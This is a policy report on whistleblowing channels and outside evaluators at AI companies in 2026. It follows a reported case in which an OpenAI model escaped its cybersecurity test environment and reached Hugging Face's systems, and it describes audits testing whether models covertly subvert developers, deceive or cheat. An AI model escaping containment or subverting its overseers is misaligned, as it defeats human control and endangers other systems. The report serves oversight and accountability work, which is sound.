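AI insiders in December 2026 have more places to take a concern than the signatories of the 2024 letter had. How useful these places are depends on the concern, so this section follows one case through all of them. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) imagines an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government, and concludes that it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

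### OpenAI's internal channel

OpenAI (2026) expanded its *Raising Concerns Policy* in January. Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company can use it. The policy lists former employees only in an appendix for the European Union.

OpenAI's policy covers any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a law or a company rule. Its examples include weak safeguards and new risks from a model's growing capabilities, so a warning that a model might escape from a test would qualify.

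OpenAI prefers staff to start by talking to colleagues and managers. Anyone uncomfortable with that can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance runs. The hotline accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who sent them. Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts and may pass it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

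Compliance checks whether the right people made the decision and had enough information, which OpenAI notes is not a formal investigation. If the right managers had known that the model might escape and had accepted the risk, Compliance could close the case without anyone asking whether they were wrong. For reports of misconduct, by contrast, an investigator collects documents and interviews those involved, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It sets no such targets for safety concerns.

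The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, made 13 recommendations on the previous version of OpenAI's policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly met eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive policy from any leading AI company. But AIWI found no right of appeal and no direct route to the board's committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. AIWI also could not tell how independent Compliance is from the company's executives, or whether an employee could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court.

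AIWI also warns that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people report internally first, so this doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than external reporting. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards had first tried to resolve the matter inside their company.

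OpenAI's policy encourages staff to speak up and says they may always go to regulators, law enforcement, legislators and other government bodies without informing the company. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, so an employee who took a confidential test result to a private recipient body could face discipline.

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn made the limits on contact with outsiders harder to judge. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. The three deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make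 AI safe on its own*, that their former colleagues now had to guess where the line was. Even if the dismissals were justified, staff who can't predict what will get them fired are likely to say less.

### Anthropic's narrower promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients: the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The intelligence agencies' procedure had no such bypass for complaints about the Director, but the scaling policy also lacks one for reports about Anthropic's chief executive.

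Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter. If it substantiates a report of a material safety risk, it will notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. AIWI noted that the separate document governing these reports seems to let research partners and outside evaluators use the channel too. Other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover ordinary lawbreaking.

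This is a firmer promise of investigation than OpenAI makes, but it covers far fewer concerns. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If they follow every step but accept a danger that an employee thinks they should not, the employee has no breach to report. An Anthropic employee who foresaw an escape like the one at OpenAI could use this channel only if the test arrangements broke one of the policy's commitments.

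The policy does help insiders in other ways. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also shares its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice if the public version were misleading.

Staff at other companies may know less about the rules that apply to them. In January 2026 AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their whistleblowing policies. One insider had told the group that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. This is understandable, since asking suggests that one has a concern to report.

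### Boards and trustees

A concern that gets past its first readers may reach the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has the final say on releasing new models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who helped develop a standard method of training language models, joined the board in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

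This committee has expertise, a member willing to criticise the company, and the power to stop a release. An outside body would struggle to match that. But the committee's members sit on the board of the organisation they are judging, and under the reporting policy Compliance decides whether a concern reaches them. The three researchers wrote to the committee directly, but only after they had lost their jobs.

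KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher. Anthropic also has a more unusual safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned public share sale, describes the trustees as financially disinterested, with the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Under the scaling policy, the company regularly briefs the trust on its risk reports and must arrange an outside review of a report if the trust requests one.

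The trustees have no financial stake, so the main objection to the chair of the Vioxx committee does not apply to them. Their power is less certain. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) reported that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant in October 2026. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The agreement that governs the trust is not public. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

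Even at full strength, the trust is better placed to replace directors than to judge a single test result before a release due next month. The scaling policy does not list the trustees among the people staff can report concerns to.

### California's two laws

California's older whistleblower statute covers only reports of lawbreaking made to the government or inside the company. SB 53 also protects reports of danger, but only from employees whose work involves addressing critical safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem may not qualify. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

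The danger must also meet a high threshold, which *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also happen in one of several ways listed in the law. When the bill was a draft, LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gave the example of a model that could provide terrorists with excellent instructions for making and using conventional explosives. Those instructions might lead to hundreds of deaths, but not in a way the draft listed. Legislators later lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 but kept a list, so the law probably still excludes this danger.

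An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have struggled to meet this standard, because few people would put the damage from a break-in at one company at a billion dollars. The employee could argue that a model able to escape once might do much worse next time, and a court might agree, but they would be risking their job on that argument.

Still, "illusion" is too strong a word, because SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company that breaks its own framework may now be breaking the law, and any employee in California can report that under the older statute without proving that 50 people might die. So someone who does not work on safety may be better protected when reporting a broken commitment than when reporting a danger.

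SB 53 also requires large companies to run an anonymous internal channel. According to AIWI, their other duties include monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and an annual notice to staff of their rights. OpenAI did not explicitly commit to these in its policy, though AIWI accepts that the company may carry them out in practice.

An insider can report a concern outside the company through the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The attorney general can take a company to court, and states have shown some willingness to do so. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. But an office of lawyers would probably need outside help to judge whether a test environment could contain a model. Ganz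 and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI reports have ready access to technical experts.

Trade secret law is a further obstacle. A 2016 federal law protects people from prosecution and lawsuits when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. LawAI points out that this excludes reports of dangers that break no law. The immunity also does not cover disclosures to a private watchdog, unless the person receiving the secret is a lawyer. An unpublished test result may well be a trade secret, so a recipient body would have to solve this problem before asking anyone to share such results.

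### New York, Illinois and Congress

Insiders in some other states have broader protection. LawAI reports that Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York's law also covers dangers to public health and safety, and neither state sets a minimum number of casualties. A researcher in New York could therefore be better protected than a colleague in San Francisco who raises the same danger. These laws help few people, though, because most of those working on the leading models are in California.

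Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar standard nationwide. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. AI executives instead signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Koch objected that under such a system each company shares only what it wants to.

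In August, Sayidali and colleagues called Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far, but thought all the proposals failed to address some of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. Ganz and Koch had described several of these pressures a month earlier. One is the risk of losing equity, which existing whistleblower laws do not explicitly protect. By self-reported figures, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Foreign employees can lose their visas along with their jobs, which makes it hard to stay and fight a case. If a safety researcher's job is to find problems, the employer may also argue that reporting one was routine work and not whistleblowing.

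Koch founded AIWI and co-wrote both the July guide and the August article, so much of this criticism comes from the same small group. In its own analysis, LawAI reached similar conclusions about the main gap, which is dangers that break no law. The points about visas and equity also seem sound regardless of who makes them, since a court award several years later is little help to someone who must leave the country within weeks.

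### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblowing tool in November 2025. Ganz and Koch, who advised on the tool, call it the first in the world to specialise in AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act.

The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53 does. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help someone to report. The directive covers only breaches of EU law, but this limit matters less than it would in America. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can be a breach. An employee in Europe who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in could reasonably have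 argued that OpenAI was failing in that duty.

The office also has real power, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand information about a model, evaluate it and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. But the process is slow. The directive gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give the sender substantive feedback, and a company may release the model before then.

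Europe is also the only place surveyed here where the law may protect someone who takes a concern to a civil society organisation. According to OpenAI's summary, such public disclosure can be protected if the authorities failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. It is uncertain whether a confidential report to a private body would count as public disclosure.

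The larger limitation is that legal protection depends on where the person works. Someone who works for OpenAI in Dublin can rely on Irish law if their employer retaliates. An engineer in San Francisco can also report to the AI Office, but European law probably would not stop an American company from firing them.

### Lawyers and support groups

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even inside the company. The lawyer can work out which laws apply and help the client document the problem without breaking them. AIWI keeps a list of organisations and lawyers who help for free, and offers grants towards insiders' defence.

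Psst, another nonprofit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. Its co-founder and director, Jennifer Gibson, a California lawyer, helped review AIWI's analysis of OpenAI's policy. These groups can help a person decide what to do, but they can't require a company to respond.

A lawyer usually can't judge whether a model is dangerous. AIWI tries to fill this gap with Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. AIWI and the insider choose the experts together.

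The service should work well when the danger lies in a method that outsiders also understand. The employee at OpenAI could have asked a security expert, without naming the company or the model, whether a certain kind of test environment can reliably contain a model that is good at hacking. The service would work less well for an employee whose worry rests on one secret result, such as a test showing that a new model can plan attacks on power grids. Without seeing the result, the expert could say only that such a capability would be alarming, which the employee already knows.

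### How the recipients compare

| Recipient | Independent of the company? | Technical skill | Protection for the insider | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | No | Yes | Company promise, plus any law that applies | Can pass a concern upwards |
| Anthropic's reporting process | No | Yes | Company promise, plus any law that applies | Can investigate breaches of its own policy |
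| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Partly | Yes | The same as for the Integrity Line | Can block a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Largely | Some | No dedicated staff channel | Can replace directors and request an outside review |
| California attorney general | Yes | Probably little | Good for breaches of law, narrow for other dangers | Can sue |
| European AI Office | Yes | Yes | Good for breaches of EU law, mainly for people working in Europe | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
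| AIWI and Psst | Yes | Some, through outside experts | Weak for confidential material, except through a lawyer | None |

The European AI Office comes closest to what the 2024 signatories wanted, but it is part of a government body and can do little for an insider fired in California. No single recipient is independent of both companies and governments, able to judge a secret technical result, safe to approach about a danger that breaks no law, and able to make a company respond. An employee in San Francisco who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in could have given the full details to OpenAI's Compliance team, which answers to the company. The employee could instead have given a version without the secrets to an independent expert, who could not have stopped the test.

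## What has outside evaluators' access to AI companies shown about confidentiality?

In 2026 OpenAI agreed to show unpublished material to four groups of outside evaluators, researchers at independent organisations who test AI models and check companies' safety claims. They saw the kind of secret results that an insider might want to show a recipient body, on terms that limited what they could repeat. These evaluators are the nearest AI equivalent of a data monitoring committee, so the terms they accepted are some evidence of how much confidentiality an AI company will grant to outsiders. That autumn OpenAI dismissed one of the employees who had dealt with the evaluators, along with two colleagues.

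### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October. A week later, the three published a letter about their dismissal, and the company replied on X that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say what the sensitive information was.

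Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported part of the accusation, which was that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest may help explain why the company was nervous about its secrets, but it is not evidence against the three researchers.

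All three deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as the reason for firing him and gave no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August.

Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them. According to Koch, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

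Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) described the three researchers as having fought to let outsiders look at the company's systems. That fits their belief that OpenAI fired them for putting safety first. It also fits OpenAI's account, since people who want outsiders to see more are also the most likely to send them too much. The two sides' statements do not establish what the messages contained, who the outside expert was, or whether anyone at OpenAI had approved the exchange.

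Korbak and OpenAI could both be telling the truth, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something the company never meant to share. This would be much less likely to cause a dispute in a clinical trial, because the trial's charter specifies who may see the data. Anyone at an AI company who deals with an outside body needs similar written instructions before sending anything.

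### What OpenAI had promised

Evaluators used to test most models after training, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo instead wanted embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems.

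Anthropic pledged to host such assessors and give them the access an employee has. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". About two weeks later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord on AI safety. Koch describes one of its four commitments as a promise to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

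Koch points out that the dismissals came two days after the signing, and accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. The timing looks bad, but the accusation goes a little too far, because a company can agree to work with an evaluator without letting each employee decide what the evaluator sees. The bigger weakness is that a company could keep the commitment, at least as Koch describes it, while showing its evaluator far less than an employee sees.

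Several groups tried to define that month what the access should involve. Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating problems in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

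OpenAI published seven principles of its own. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. The delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify when an assessor finds that one of the company's safety claims is wrong, because outsiders can't exploit that finding and may be relying on the claim.

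### The terms of the November assessments

OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims the team will check: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans two public reports.

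METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. It can sample versions of the model saved during training and read the records of the company's monitors. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI and METR had to agree on the run and the access first.

Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but the sponsor of a clinical trial could hardly buy the committee that monitors the trial.

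The fourth assessor, Transluce, is a nonprofit research lab that has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. It set out its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- **Access.** Transluce can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read their unedited written reasoning. It can also see selected tests, many transcripts and some safety documents. It may ask for more, and OpenAI decides.
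- **Payment.** Neither Transluce nor its staff take money from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides the devices and workspace.
- **Staff.** OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions, the removal of confidential material before others see it.
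- **Internal-only models.** Transluce may not publish any results about them.
- **The full findings.** An unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can block a release.

Refusing payment avoids the kind of tie that discredited the chair of the Vioxx committee. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* likewise states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for future access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have yet to settle the details, so Transluce will probably be writing up its findings while it negotiates for better access. A monitoring committee, by contrast, usually serves for the whole trial.

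OpenAI's right to request redactions covers intellectual property and "other non-public information". The right has few limits, because almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. It is somewhat narrower with Apollo. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. These two reasons may be hard to tell apart in practice, since the evidence for an unfavourable finding will usually be confidential too.

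The most restrictive of Transluce's terms is the ban on publishing about internal-only models. If Apollo is right that the Hugging Face problem arose well before the end of development, an assessor under this rule could have found it but been unable to tell the public. The assessor could have told the Safety and Security Committee, which would then have had the evidence and the power to act on it, but nobody outside OpenAI would have known whether the committee acted.

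### Why an employee could not confide in an assessor

Apollo's terms prevent worried OpenAI employees from talking freely to its embedded assessors. The assessors might otherwise seem ideal people to talk to, because they understand the technology, come from an independent organisation and are already in the building. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that OpenAI pre-approves the employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must bring the company in before they discuss anything substantive.

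If the employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in had gone to an assessor under this rule, the assessor would have had to stop the conversation and contact OpenAI. OpenAI would then have learned that an employee wanted to talk, and probably which one, before the assessor had heard what the danger was. The employee would have been better off reporting anonymously to OpenAI's own hotline, which does not reveal the sender.

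Employees on the approved list are not much safer, because OpenAI knows who they are and could probably guess the source of a surprising question. Apollo also cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard.

The attestation rule makes sense for an assessment. It protects the public from rumours and misunderstandings, and it obliges the company to confirm a fact or refuse to. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Establishing the fact independently instead could also help an insider, because a remark in conversation may lead an assessor to records that prove the same point, so the assessor need not mention the person who made it. But the assessor can see those records only if the company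 grants access.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers talking to employees important because they can point out what an outsider has missed. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

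OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally and can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access "deep" and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

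This defence is partly fair. OpenAI admitted the assessors voluntarily, as Mowshowitz acknowledged while arguing that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. A company that suspects a recent leak also has good reason to control who talks to visitors. But letting assessors ask for more interviews does not protect confidentiality, because a request to speak to a particular employee identifies that employee. OpenAI set up the programme to check its safety claims, and an assessor can do that reasonably well without hearing from anyone in secret, but a body that receives confidential concerns could not work under the same rule.

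### The December dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot, and calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. Transluce has a similar right, and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

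Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements.

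Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced and was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". This seems right, because Apollo cannot learn from part of one model's training whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. But Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have meant to add more access later, and the talks were continuing in early December.

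The announcement had left plenty of room for such a disagreement, because OpenAI promised access to "selected" models without naming them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, presumably because some access was better than none and might lead to more. Unlike a monitoring committee with a charter, Apollo was still arguing about access after OpenAI had announced the work, and it could apply pressure mainly by complaining in public.

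Still, without the complaint, a reader of Apollo's eventual reports might have assumed that six people had spent four months looking at whatever they thought important. Chen's response shows that OpenAI treated a statement about the limits of the work as an attempt to apply pressure, which it probably was. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may therefore hesitate to use its right to make such a statement.

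### When readers cannot see the evidence

METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, the report raised concern among researchers about how close the leading companies were to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. An outside evaluator can therefore inform the public about how a company works internally without an employee having to risk their job. But readers of such reports also need to know what the company has kept out of them.

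If an evaluator reports only that a company removed material, readers have to guess whether it mattered. The evaluator can add that the removal affected its conclusions, as OpenAI's terms allow Apollo and Transluce to do. Reporting that the missing material made the company look worse would help readers most. A recipient body would want the right to report this, and would have to agree on it with the company before seeing any evidence, because a company is unlikely to grant it afterwards if the evidence is damaging.

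A trial's monitoring committee must avoid this kind of hint because it could ruin the trial. Publicly revealing that a company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared wouldn't spoil an experiment, but a hint could still do harm if it helped attackers find the weaknesses.

### Compared with a committee's closed session

A monitoring committee's closed session keeps results secret from the people running the trial, while confidentiality in embedded assessments mostly keeps the company's secrets from the public. The table compares a well-run committee with the published terms at OpenAI.

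| Question | Trial committee in closed session | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company already know the results? | Usually not | Yes, except for tests the assessors run themselves |
| Who settles what the outsiders see? | A charter agreed in advance | An initial agreement, after which OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Who approves the outsiders? | The sponsor, usually at the start | OpenAI |
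| Can they hear from someone without the company knowing? | Yes, in the closed session | No, if an employee not on Apollo's approved list comes forward |
| What does the company receive? | A short recommendation | The report itself, before publication |
| Can they tell the public about obstruction? | Seldom, unless the charter or a public agency allows it | Yes, in outline |

The assessors have more recourse in a dispute with the company (last row). When Merck resisted an early analysis of the heart data, the chair of the Vioxx committee had no agreed right to say so in public. Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can tell readers if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

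Outside evaluators are worse off when they need privacy from the company. Critics objected that a Merck employee sat in on the Vioxx committee's deliberations. Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's offices, on devices OpenAI provides. These precautions are reasonable for protecting unreleased models, and there is no sign that OpenAI intends to read the evaluators' notes. But a cautious insider would have to assume that a company can see what happens on its equipment. A confidential conversation with an outside body would have to happen elsewhere, on devices the company does not control.

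## Who should sit on the body, and who should appoint and pay them?

The organisation that receives insiders' concerns could be a government office, a non-profit, an industry body, or a body set up by law that no government department directs. This choice shapes much of the rest of the design, because it determines which laws protect the insider and who can cut the organisation's budget or dismiss its members.

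### A government office

In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommended that California set up a secure hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, but the proposal was their own. They feared that without such an office, nobody would have a clear duty to process a warning and officials might ignore it. Placing the body within government also fits existing law best, because most whistleblower statutes protect reports to the government and few protect reports to private groups.

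The main risk is how the information might be used afterwards. Bullock and Arnold list "sharing information with key partners" as a benefit, but those partners may have aims other than safety. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department acted on a report that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and use it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the report. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own non-US employees, and Anthropic disabled the affected systems worldwide. The commerce secretary said the review was meant to "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

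Whoever made that report, a foreign employee who reported the same flaw to a government office could have lost access to their own work as a result. A law could bar the office from passing on a concern without the insider's consent, except to prevent imminent deaths. That would help, but officials who control the office's staff and budget could still pressure it.

### A non-profit

A non-profit could probably open within months, and insiders who distrust both their employer and the government might trust it. Its main legal weakness is that insiders who give a private group trade secrets usually have no protection.

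A contract between the body and each company could ease concerns about confidentiality. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that a company's ethics board, which can be a separate organisation working under contract, could give whistleblowers a trusted contact point. They argue that confidentiality would then be less of a problem than with a complete outsider.

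But a company can end a contract or ignore the other party. Schuett and colleagues describe how Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans in 2022 for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which alerted the public but effectively ended the board. If the members of a recipient body resigned in protest, they would also abandon every insider whose concern was still open.

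### The industry's planned authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

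Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. Its reported functions don't include hearing concerns from staff, though this would be a natural extension of incident reporting.

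An industry host would have money, computing power and technical staff, and the companies that created it would find it awkward to withhold evidence. Because it would serve several companies, it could also notice the same flaw at two of them. But the companies would be paying the organisation that heard accusations against them. Each might welcome an investigation of its rivals, yet a finding that their shared methods are unsafe would hurt all three. FINRA is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and must approve its rules. The planned authority would have no such supervisor, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

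The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan, 李 reports that the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. If the authority's reporting channel had the same limits, staff at the excluded developers would have nowhere to take their concerns.

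李 also lists people under consideration as scientific advisers, some of whom the companies may not have approached. They include Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Neither is an obvious apologist for the industry, but METR would presumably want to be certified as an auditor by the authority, and Christiano would be advising on standards for a company he helps govern.

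### A body created by law but kept at arm's length

A legislature can create a body by statute and bar ministers and agencies from directing it, as many countries do with their central banks. The statute can also protect insiders who report to the body, require companies to respond to it, and guarantee its income. A contract with a reluctant company is unlikely to achieve all of that.

The drawback is that legislatures are slow and can later weaken whatever they create. Congress looks unpromising, but California may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a November report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors for AI labs. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature from January to put the report's recommendations into law. A bill that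 creates monitors could also create a body to receive concerns.

An arm's-length body under California law looks like the best of these hosts, because most people working on the leading models are in the state. But a state cannot override federal trade secret law, so the companies or Congress would have to protect insiders from federal trade secret claims when they report dangers that break no law. A non-profit with contracts could start sooner and later transfer its open cases to the California body, if the insiders agreed. The industry should help pay for the body but not host it.

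### A panel of seven and a pool of experts

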